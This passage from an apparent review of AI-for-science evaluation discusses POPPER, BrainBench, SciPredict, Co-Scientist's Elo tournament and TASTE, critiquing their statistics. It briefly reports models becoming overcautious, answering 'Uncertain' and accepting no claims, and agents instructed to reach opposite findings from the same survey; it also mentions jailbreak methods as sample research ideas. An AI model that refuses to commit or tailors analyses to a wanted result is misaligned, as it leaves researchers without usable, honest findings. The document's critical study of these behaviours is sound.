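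P-Bench treats one analysis as correct, but real data often allow several defensible ones. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both had to make choices an epidemiologist could defend. The first reported a p-value of 0.0006 and the second 0.855.

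POPPER's formula would convert these into e-values of 20.4 and 0.54, so the first analysis alone would be enough to accept the hypothesis. POPPER does not tell its agents which result to find, and Huang and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate manipulation. But the execution agent has the same freedom because it looks at the data before choosing a test.

Fa and Culjak also object that POPPER only analyses existing databases. "ZAP70 regulates IL-2", for example, is a claim about cause and effect, but a correlation between two genes can have other explanations. POPPER's framework would accept p-values from laboratory experiments, but as of April 2026 Fa and Culjak knew of no system that used it this way. *E-valuator* (2025) applied sequential hypothesis testing to a related problem, the reliability of the models that judge an agent's work.

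### When a model gives the verdict

Many other systems rely on a model's opinion to rank hypotheses or decide whether they are valid. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark from a 2026 ICML workshop, tested whether several agents that propose, criticise and try to refute claims can reduce the false discovery rate. It used five language models and covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgments of whether an idea is new.

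Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and often answered "Uncertain". In many settings they accepted no claims, so the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted claims that are false, was undefined. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything and had a false discovery rate of 75%. Accepting every claim would give a rate equal to the share of all claims that are false, so this result suggests that GPT-5.4 filtered out very little.

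Repeated self-refinement raised the false discovery rate for every model in the benchmark. Huang and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. When a critic revised the output of a simple coding agent, false positives rose from 2% to 10% on the IL-2 hypotheses and from 0.4% to 6.7% on the interferon-gamma hypotheses, but fell from 14.5% to 11.7% on DiscoveryBench.

A system can also abstain according to an explicit rule. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, have a language model split a claim into conditions that must hold and mark the critical ones. A smaller model then estimates, for each condition and each sentence of evidence, the probability that the sentence supports the condition and the probability that it contradicts it. The system refutes the claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition and supports it only if the evidence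 supports all of them. Otherwise it answers "not enough information". The confidence score that decides whether it abstains is

confidence = largest value of |support − contradiction| among the critical conditions

Because the formula takes the largest value, one clear condition is enough for high confidence, even if there is no evidence about the others.

The researchers tested six language models, including GPT-5.2, on scientific claims from the SciFact benchmark. When the system answered every time, about 60% of its answers were wrong. When it withheld the least confident 20%, the error rate among the rest fell to about 50%. But a version without the evidence check scored 100% by answering "not enough information" every time. That must have been the correct label for every claim in the test, so these results do not show whether the system can tell true claims from false ones.

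The second benchmark, PubMedQA, consists of yes, no or maybe questions about the abstracts of medical papers. When the system withheld the least confident 20% of its answers, the error rate among the rest rose for all six models, from 51.5% to 56.0% with GPT-4o-mini and from 65.0% to 65.6% with GPT-5.2. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that withholding answers often halved the error rate, but this can't have happened at coverage that high.

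## Predicting experimental results: BrainBench and SciPredict

POPPER tests hypotheses on existing data. A model that could predict the result of a new experiment would help a laboratory decide which experiments to run, if the laboratory knew which predictions to trust. Two benchmarks measure how accurate models' predictions are and whether confidence tracks accuracy, and their results on confidence appear to conflict. On BrainBench, models were right more often when they were more confident. On SciPredict, the models' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, while human experts could often tell which results were predictable.

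### How BrainBench works

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built BrainBench from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, neuroscientists wrote a second version with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The background and methods stayed the same, and the altered abstract had to remain coherent. The task was to pick the original from each pair.

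Human experts simply chose one. For the models, the researchers measured the perplexity of each version, which is a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ))

Here t is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the size of the difference in perplexity as its confidence.

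Fifteen open models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, were right 81.4% of the time on average. The 171 experts, who had ten years of experience on average, were right 63.4% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Among answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the topic, the experts' accuracy was 66.2%. Models tuned for conversation did worse than their base versions.

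### Ranking without probabilities

Luo and colleagues tested the confidence measure by sorting the 200 cases by the size of the perplexity difference, dividing them into 20 groups and calculating the accuracy in each. Accuracy rose with confidence for all fifteen models. This shows discrimination, although the paper describes the models as well calibrated. Calibration compares predicted probabilities with success rates, and a perplexity difference is not a probability, so an expected calibration error can't be calculated.

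The size of the perplexity difference also depends on the length and general difficulty of the text, which are unrelated to the result. Suppose two versions of a 200-token abstract differ in one word, and the model assigns the original word three times the probability of the altered one. If the original version has a perplexity of 8 and every other token has the same probability in both versions, the altered version has a perplexity of 8.044, a difference of 0.044. If the original's perplexity is 16, the same probability ratio gives a difference of 0.088. In an abstract twice as long with a perplexity of 8, it gives 0.022.

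Turning these differences into probabilities would take recalibration. The researchers fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that Platt scaling uses, but only to confirm that confidence and correctness rise together. The experts rated their confidence on a slider from 1 to 100, and their fitted curve rises from about 50% correct at the lowest confidence to about 73% at the highest. The published slope is rounded to a single digit, so the upper figure could be between 63% and 82%.

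Different models tended to have difficulty with the same cases. The average correlation between two models' difficulty rankings was 0.75, while the correlation between models and experts was only 0.15. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and models could complement each other. However, the low correlation with experts is partly due to noise, because each expert saw only six of the 200 cases, leaving about five human answers per case. The high correlation between models suggests that asking a second model would add little information, much as several programs written by one model often share an error.

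### How SciPredict works

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked for predictions without showing a finished abstract. Scientists extracted 405 tasks from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after 31 March 2025. Each task describes the experimental setup and the measurements and ends with a question about the result. Building the benchmark took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000.

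The questions come in three formats:

- Multiple choice (40%), with three or four options. One question asks how three copper catalysts compare in breaking down hydrogen peroxide at two temperatures.
- Free text (32%), which a language model grades against criteria written by an expert. One question asks what X-ray measurements will reveal about whether palladium oxide is the active catalyst when hydrogen is released from a formate solution. The correct answer is that it plays no direct role.
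- Numerical (28%), where the answer has to fall in an accepted range. One question asks for the duration of a fast electrical process in a light-driven electrode, and accepts anything from 0.0002 to 0.0042 seconds.

SciPredict tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with web search turned off. Newer models have since replaced these, so their accuracy probably understates what current models can do. With each answer, the model rated its confidence, the difficulty of the question, and the feasibility of answering it without running the experiment, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

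Accuracy ranged from about 15% for the small Llama 3.1 8B to 25% for Gemini 3 Pro, while experts got 20%. Each question had only one expert answer, so the best model's five-point lead could be due to chance. Adding background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three points on average but hardly changed their confidence. When models wrote their own notes, accuracy usually fell.

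### What the experts' ratings show

According to Sehwag and colleagues, models stayed at around 20% accuracy whatever their confidence, while the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they rated questions more predictable. This comparison uses confidence ratings for the models but feasibility ratings for the experts, whose accuracy rose steeply only with feasibility. The table shows the experts' accuracy before they saw the background notes, with the number of questions in brackets.

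| Rating | Accuracy by confidence | Accuracy by feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% (50) | 3% (65) |
| 2 | 13% (96) | 6% (135) |
| 3 | 17% (92) | 12% (49) |
| 4 | 29% (147) | 27% (107) |
| 5 | 30% (20) | 76% (49) |

Experts were wrong 70% of the time even when they were very confident. But a laboratory that relied only on predictions for the 49 questions with the top feasibility rating would have used 12% of the predictions, and 37 of those 49 would have been correct.

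These counts are enough to calculate an AUROC for each rating. The figures for models are approximate because they come from averages over three runs.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Experts' feasibility rating | 0.83 |
| Experts' confidence | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2's confidence | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2's feasibility rating | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's confidence | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro's confidence | 0.51 |

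The experts' confidence scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.2's, and both scores are close to what the question format alone would give. Numerical questions were the hardest for everyone. Ranking multiple-choice questions first, free-text questions second and numerical questions last would score 0.61 for both the experts' answers and GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 2.8 on numerical questions and 3.8 or higher on the others, so its confidence may reflect little more than the format.

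The models were also far more confident than the experts, whose average rating was 3.0 out of 5. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.4 and Qwen 3 235B averaged 4.7, although Qwen was right only 17% of the time. A rating from 1 to 5 is not a probability either, so SciPredict, like BrainBench, measures discrimination and cannot give an exact calibration error.

### Limits of the human baseline

The experts' feasibility ratings are the strongest result in SciPredict, but there are reasons to treat them with caution. In the example the paper prints, the expert gives this rating last, after answering the question twice and reading the background notes, and has to justify it in writing. Models gave all their ratings along with the answer. The extra time and information should make an expert better at judging whether a question is predictable.

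The experts may also have been able to look things up. The example question is about a ratio measured in collisions of gold nuclei. The expert answered 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and cited figures from earlier papers that reported similar measurements. The expert then rated the question "very feasible" because published results already pointed to the answer. If experts gave many of the top ratings for this reason, the ratings partly measure whether the expert found a close precedent. The models had no web search, so they could not look for one.

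The group of experts was also small. The percentages given for their degrees and fields fit 39 people, which would mean about ten questions each, so the habits of a handful of them could shape the whole pattern. Some questions were also loosely matched to the people who answered them. The paper describes the questions as closely matched to each person's specialism, but it lists zoology among the backgrounds of those who answered questions on optics, quantum physics and particle physics.

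Despite these limits, the experts' ratings reflected something about the questions themselves, since models that had not seen the ratings also did better on questions the experts considered predictable. A laboratory could use such ratings to decide when to consult a model.

### Why the two benchmarks differ

One possible explanation is that choosing between two options is easier than answering an open question. Format does matter in SciPredict. Gemini 3 Pro got 36% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 22% for free text and 13% for numbers, and rewriting multiple-choice questions as free text lowered the accuracy of nearly all models. But format can't explain the whole gap. If a model preferred the true result to any single alternative 81.4% of the time, as on BrainBench, it would beat three independent alternatives with probability

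0.814³ = 0.54

That is well above Gemini's 36%. The experts scored 27% on these questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but did clearly better than chance on BrainBench, so SciPredict's questions are harder to answer.

How the wrong answers were made may explain part of this. Scientists who already knew the result wrote each BrainBench abstract, and they tend to introduce a study in a way that leads up to its findings. An edited result may fit that introduction slightly less well, even if nothing contradicts it. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when models saw only the altered sentences, so the models were using the rest of the abstract and not relying mainly on awkward wording in the edits. They may have predicted the result from the methods, as the researchers believe, or picked up hints in the framing. SciPredict removes most of the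 framing, because its reviewers rejected tasks whose descriptions revealed the answer.

Exposure during training is a less likely explanation. If models had seen the SciPredict papers, their scores would be too high, and the gap between the benchmarks would be even larger. For BrainBench, the concern is that preprints of the 2023 papers were in the training data. Luo and colleagues checked this in three ways:

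- They compared each text's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A memorised text has a low perplexity even if it is hard to compress. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.
- They found that models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although early papers are more likely to have had a preprint in the training data.
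- They trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints. The largest, with 774 million parameters, scored 72%, which is above the experts' 63% with no possibility of having seen the answers.

The third check is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on detecting memorisation after the fact. But it doesn't rule out that exposure contributed to the larger models' remaining nine-point lead.

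The two studies also measured confidence differently, which affects how well it can rank answers. BrainBench's perplexity difference can take a different value for every case. In SciPredict, GPT-5.2 gave almost every answer a confidence of 2 or 4, and Gemini 3 Pro almost always chose 4 or 5. With only two values in regular use, many answers tie, so the ratings are less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities might have contained more information, but Sehwag and colleagues used only stated ratings, partly because many providers hide the probabilities. Luo and colleagues used only probabilities. Neither study tried the other's method on its own questions, so comparing their results can't separate the effect of the confidence measure from the effect of the questions.

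### Ranking hypotheses by likelihood

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, August 2026) comes closer to comparing the two methods on the same material. It uses 1,323 papers in 12 disciplines from ResearchBench, an existing collection. Each paper comes with a summary of earlier research, a research question and 16 candidate hypotheses, one of which is the published paper's own. Choosing at random would find it 6.25% of the time.

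Seven open models, with 1 to 20 billion parameters, scored each hypothesis separately. The model read the background, the question and the hypothesis, and the researchers averaged one of two scores over the n tokens of the hypothesis:

surprise score = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ)

raw score = −(1/n) × Σ zᵢ

The hypothesis with the lowest score ranked first. The surprise score is the logarithm of the perplexity used in BrainBench, applied only to the hypothesis. In the raw score, zᵢ is the token's logit, the number that the model computes for each possible token before converting all of them into probabilities:

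p(xᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(z), summed over every token in the vocabulary

Two tokens can have the same surprise but different raw scores. For example, if one token has a logit of 10 and another has a logit of 4, but each has a probability of 0.5 in its own position, both have a surprise of 0.69, while their raw scores are −10 and −4. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training to predict text does not directly determine the overall level of the logits, which the raw score depends on. This may be why the raw score's results vary so much from model to model.

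For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-5 all 16 hypotheses at once and asked for the five most plausible in order.

| Method | Published hypothesis ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.25% | 31.25% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 16.6% | 41.7% |
| Surprise score, average of seven models | 33.1% | 62.1% |
| Raw score, average of seven models | 32.8% | 59.4% |
| Raw score, Llama 3.2 1B | 53.1% | 77.4% |

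Averaged over both scores, the open models ranked the published hypothesis first for 33.0% of the papers, twice GPT-5's share. Most of the useful information in GPT-5's ranking was in its first choice. Its second to fifth choices together included the published hypothesis 25.1% of the time, about as often as four random picks would.

The paper also reports that the published hypothesis beat a rival in only 37.4% of GPT-5's pairwise comparisons, but this below-chance figure is an artefact of the scoring. Whenever GPT-5 left the published hypothesis out of its top five, the scoring counted it as losing to all fifteen others, although GPT-5 had not ranked it against the other ten it left out. Counting those ten as ties raises the figure to about 57%.

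### How much the likelihood result proves

The 53.1% for Llama 3.2 1B is the highest of 14 combinations of model and score, and Rajwal and colleagues chose it after seeing the results. Each result has a standard error of about 1.35 points, so if all 14 combinations were equally good, the best would come out about 2.3 points too high on average, according to the winner's-luck formula from the discussion of program search. The actual lead over the next best model, at 45.8%, is 7.3 points. The greater risk is that the combination suits this set of hypotheses and would not lead on another. With the same raw score, Gemma 2 2B found the published hypothesis only 13.5% of the time, possibly because it is built to compress its largest logits.

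Some models may have been trained on the papers in ResearchBench, which date from 2024 onwards. The training data of four of the seven models extends to April 2024 or later, and to January 2025 for Gemma 4 12B. However, the two Llama models had the best results overall although their data ends in December 2023, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

Wording is harder to rule out. The published hypotheses are based on experts' writing and may read better than the fifteen alternatives, in which case a low surprise score would partly reflect fluency. Scoring the hypotheses without the background, as Luo and colleagues did with isolated sentences, would help test this. If the published hypothesis still ranked first about as often, its rank would depend more on its wording than on how well it answers the research question.

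The comparison with prompting is also limited to one model and one prompt. GPT-5 considered 16 hypotheses at once, while the open models scored them one at a time, so the difference could come from the task layout as well as the type of signal. Michael et al. and Phalod each compared both types of signal within the same model and found neither consistently better.

The task is to recognise the hypothesis that scientists published, which may be false. A model that favours conventional ideas could do well on this task but reject an unusual hypothesis that is correct. Luo and colleagues also warn that scientists might drop a study because a model predicts a different result from the one they expect. That study could be especially valuable if the model has learned a mistaken belief from the literature.

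### Learning from the results of past research

All of these models learned to predict results as a by-product of learning to predict text. Luo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, which raised its BrainBench accuracy by 3%. Training directly on the outcomes of past experiments appears to help much more, at least in AI research, where outcomes are easy to collect.

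Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as two methods of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which would work better. They took the ideas and results from conference papers. The idea that did better on more of a paper's benchmarks counted as better, and the researchers left out ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. At least one idea in every test pair was published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model. Student annotators checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the share of wrong labels found in spot checks fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the fourth.

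The system also searched for related papers from before the cut-off date and summarised them. With these summaries but no training on outcomes, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the pairs right. After training on the outcomes of the 6,000 earlier pairs, it got 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the examples alone were not enough. GPT-4.1 got only 48% when it was trained to write out its reasoning before answering. The researchers suspect that reasoning written by a model with almost no skill at the task was too poor to learn from.

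The scoring rule complicates the 51.9%. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right both times. Accuracy is therefore

accuracy = s × r

where s is the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer in both orders, and r is the share of those answers that are right. A model that flips a coin each time gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and a model that always picks the first idea gets 0%. Only a guesser who sticks to each guess gets 50%. Wen and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than random guessing, but 51.9% could also come from a model that is consistent on 70% of pairs and right on 74% of those. Some of the improvement to 77% may therefore be greater consistency. Being consistent is useful in itself, but it is not the same as being better at predicting research.

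The comparison with experts covered 45 pairs in natural language processing, judged by 25 paid researchers from the field. Five people judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%. The system was right on 29, or 64.4%, even though it had to be right in both orders of the pair. Choosing the best expert for each topic after seeing the results gave 27, or 60%. The sample is too small to establish how large the system's advantage is, but it suggests that specialists find these outcomes hard to predict.

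A model could also score well by simply favouring the newer idea, since papers usually report that their new method beats older ones. When Wen and colleagues divided the test pairs by whether the newer idea had won, accuracy was similar in each group. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea also made little difference, but the system slightly favoured longer descriptions.

In a final test, the researchers used 35 ideas from an earlier project in which people had tested unpublished ideas, some of them proposed by an AI system. Neither the ideas nor the results had appeared online. The system's accuracy fell to 63.6%, which suggests that some of its skill depends on ideas resembling those in published papers. Unpublished ideas include many that failed, and a system that chooses which experiments to run would have to judge such ideas. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which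 predictions are wrong, so a laboratory would still need a separate score to identify the roughly one in three that are.

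## Google's Co-Scientist: ranking hypotheses in an internal tournament

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates hypotheses and rates them by having a language model compare them in pairs, much as chess federations rate players from their games. The ratings can help a laboratory decide which hypotheses to test first. They depend on a model's judgment of written arguments, before anyone has done an experiment. Co-Scientist does not run statistical tests on data, as POPPER does, or score hypotheses by the probability of their wording.

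### From a research goal to a ranked list

A scientist enters a goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain leukaemia, and can add constraints, reviews and ideas. A Supervisor program then divides the work among six agents, all of which ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 model in the 2025 version:

- The Generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts.
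- The Reflection agent reviews them. A quick first review discards those that are plainly flawed or already known. Later reviews search the literature, check each underlying assumption separately and go through the proposed mechanism step by step to find where it might fail.
- The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates and to match related ideas against each other.
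- The Ranking agent runs the tournament.
- The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the top-ranked ones. It leaves the originals in place, so a bad revision has to win matches before it can outrank a good hypothesis.
- The Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms and the patterns behind wins and losses, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts. The agent also writes the final overview for the scientist.

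This cycle resembles AlphaEvolve's, but AlphaEvolve gets its scores by running programs, while in Co-Scientist the same model writes, reviews and judges the hypotheses. An error in the model's knowledge can therefore go uncorrected at every stage. Literature searches may correct some of these errors, but they can't provide results from experiments that haven't been done.

### How a match changes a rating

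Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. When two top-ranked hypotheses meet, the Ranking agent simulates a scientific debate over several turns and then picks a winner. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single brief comparison, which saves computing. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, which first computes how likely hypothesis A is to beat hypothesis B from their current ratings:

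expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the match, the system adjusts the rating:

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − expected score of A)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose K is 32, a common value in chess, and a new hypothesis rated 1200 is matched against one rated 1400. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76 = 24 points and rises to 1224, while its opponent falls to 1376. If it loses, it drops only 8 points, because a loss was the likely outcome.

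The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every hypothesis would not change its result. The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average stays at 1200 whether most of the hypotheses are true or all of them are false. A rating of 1400 therefore means that the system ranks a hypothesis above most of the others, but it does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true.

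Co-Scientist's debates compare hypotheses on novelty and testability as well as correctness, so a surprising idea that is easy to test can beat a familiar one that is more likely to be right. These criteria may be sensible for choosing research, but they make the rating a poor confidence score.

Luck also affects the ratings. If 100 hypotheses were equally good and every match were a coin toss, then with K at 32 their ratings would settle to a standard deviation of about 54 points. The leader would be about 135 points above the average, which would look like a meaningful lead on a ranked list.

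### Evidence that ratings track quality

The most direct evidence comes from questions with known answers. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist the hardest questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, as research goals and ranked its answers in the tournament. They grouped the answers into bands of 50 rating points and found that accuracy tended to rise with the rating. Because some bands might have contained more easy questions, they also measured each question's difficulty by having Gemini 2.0 answer it 32 times on its own. Co-Scientist's top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

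The ratings therefore separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent on such questions, but more than a fifth of the winning answers were wrong. The questions also have settled answers that a model can often reach from published knowledge, while a new hypothesis by definition goes beyond what has been published.

Other evidence in the preprint relies on the rating. Across 203 research goals, the best hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than the best from early on. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, Co-Scientist's hypotheses also came to be rated higher than the experts' own best guesses. Ratings could rise because the hypotheses improved, or because they fit the judge's preferences more closely, since the Meta-review agent gives the other agents feedback on what has been winning. Gottweis and colleagues caution that hypotheses may get higher ratings for features unrelated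 to accuracy or to what scientists want.

For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts also directly ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three language models, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and average ratings of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. But random ranking would give an average of 2.5. Over 11 goals, that adds up to 27.5, compared with Co-Scientist's 26, so a slightly different choice by one or two experts would have erased the lead.

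A larger evaluation covered 78 proposals for using existing drugs against cancer. Six oncologists mostly agreed that the proposals were well argued and clinically relevant. However, another expert had already removed the implausible ones, and the oncologists judged written plans, not results.

### How hypotheses reached the laboratory

The researchers tested some of the drugs proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, on cancer cells. Oncologists chose five of 30 top-ranked candidates, favouring drugs that act on several of the disease's known pathways. Three of the five reduced the cells' survival. These drugs already had some supporting evidence, so the researchers then asked for candidates that nobody had tried against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the top of the new ranking, and one, KIRA6, worked in three cell lines.

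In total, four of the eight highly ranked drugs succeeded. No low-ranked drugs went through the same tests, so the results cannot show whether the ranking helped. If half of the low-ranked candidates would also have harmed the cells, the tournament did not improve the selection. The sample is also too small to support a firm conclusion. Even if eight low-ranked drugs had been tested and all had failed, the chance of all four successes landing in the highly ranked group by luck would have been 70 in 1,820, or 3.8%.

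The success rate reflects the experts' judgment as well as the system's, because the experts used their own knowledge of the disease to choose five of the 30 candidates. Gottweis and colleagues call these results preliminary because a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may do nothing for patients.

The other two follow-ups have similar limits. Co-Scientist proposed three targets for treating liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, and drugs aimed at such targets reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. For the third, microbiologists asked why certain mobile pieces of DNA occur in many species of bacteria, having already found the answer but not yet published it. Within two days, Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation, that these pieces of DNA use the tails of different viruses to reach new hosts. This is a fair test of one hypothesis against a known result, but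 a success rate can't be estimated from one case.

### From the preprint to the *Nature* paper

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the journal version, appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026). Google DeepMind's announcement, *Co-Scientist* (2026), describes the same six agents and an Elo tournament. The 2025 version relied mainly on web search. The newer one also uses ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and UniProt, a database of proteins, and it uses most of its computation to check hypotheses against literature and data. Google has also begun to offer the system to individual researchers.

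Google Cloud's slides *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026) report that the liver study was published in the journal *Advanced Science* in December 2025. For leukaemia, the slides cite the 2025 preprint and describe the same selection by oncologists. Google DeepMind's announcement calls Co-Scientist reliable but gives no figure for how often its top-ranked hypotheses turn out to be right.

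### Ideas rated before and after execution

To learn whether advance ratings predict results, researchers have to carry out ideas regardless of their ratings. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this for research on language models in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They took ideas from their earlier study, in which expert reviewers had rated ideas from an AI system above those from human researchers. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

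The researchers recruited 43 people with experience in the field and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic of their choice. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system, and neither the participants nor the reviewers knew which were which. Participants could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average, then submitted their code and a short paper. 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

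The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. Effectiveness fell by 1.9 points for the AI ideas and by less than 0.1 for the human ones. Poor execution is an unlikely explanation, since reviewers rated both groups nearly the same for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The drop also did not come from selecting ideas that had scored high by luck, because the researchers did not pick ideas for their high ratings. Once reviewers could examine an experiment, they considered more aspects of each project and found weaknesses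 that had not been apparent in the proposal.

After execution, the human ideas averaged higher on every score, though this reversal is less certain than the drop. The difference is significant for three of the four scores if each review counts as a separate observation, but several reviews concern the same project. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, no difference was significant.

The steady averages for human ideas don't show that experts can judge each idea well in advance. An average can hold steady even when individual ratings predict little, as with the forecaster who gives every program a 30% chance. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after execution. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the ideas that most excited reviewers beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores afterward.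 A laboratory would have gained little by using these ratings to choose among proposals.

### Matching experts' preferences

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can predict which AI safety research proposals experts prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

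The benchmark keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and for each one the model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and most other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

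Even the 60% could be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a score from random guessing has a standard error of 5.2 points. If all 19 models tested had preferences unrelated to the experts' and to one another's, the best would still score about 60% on average. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it used more computing for its reasoning, which suggests some real ability. It improved by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time.

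Two biases explain some of the failures. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite being instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models gained 17 points on those 18 pairs.

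Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models.

### Whether experts' labels are a fair standard

The human figure of 77% is an estimate of how often researchers agree when comparing two proposals. For each proposal in a pair, Baig and colleagues randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person who provided the label. They then checked whether the two scores ranked the proposals in the same order as the label. Agreement was 83% where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but this was true of only 50 pairs.

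Both figures apply to pairs that the researchers had filtered for clear preferences. Before the discussions, researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and afterwards they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% only among judgments held with strong confidence, and further when the scores had to be at least two points apart. The experts' confidence was therefore informative, as their feasibility ratings were on SciPredict, but on most proposals they had no shared opinion for a model to match.

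Recordings of the discussions suggest that 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. An experiment could settle the disagreements about techniques, but not those about value. Limited time may also have contributed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimates that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objects that the models had little reasoning and no web search.

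Agreement is also only a proxy for being right, as with programs that share a bug. Suppose each pair has a proposal that would really lead to better research, and each expert identifies it with probability q. If their errors are independent, two experts agree with probability

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 77% then gives q = 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would score only 87%, and a model that scores 60% would pick the better one about 64% of the time. If the experts share mistaken expectations, q could be far lower with the same agreement. If q were 0.6, a model that always picked the better proposal would score 60%, the same as Fable 5.

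The ten researchers may share the same mistakes, since they all came from two organisations, and nobody has carried out the proposals. In Wen and colleagues' study of AI research ideas with known results, experts did no better than guessing. TASTE is a reasonable test of whether a model could give feedback in place of these researchers, but a low score doesn't establish that the model is bad at picking research that works.

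Other benchmarks use later outcomes instead of expert opinion. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) uses how quickly papers gathered citations, which measures attention as much as correctness. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results. A model designs a series of experiments on one of eight AI research problems, using the results of each to plan the next, and a separate coding agent runs them. The score depends on how much computation the model needs to match the best human attempt.

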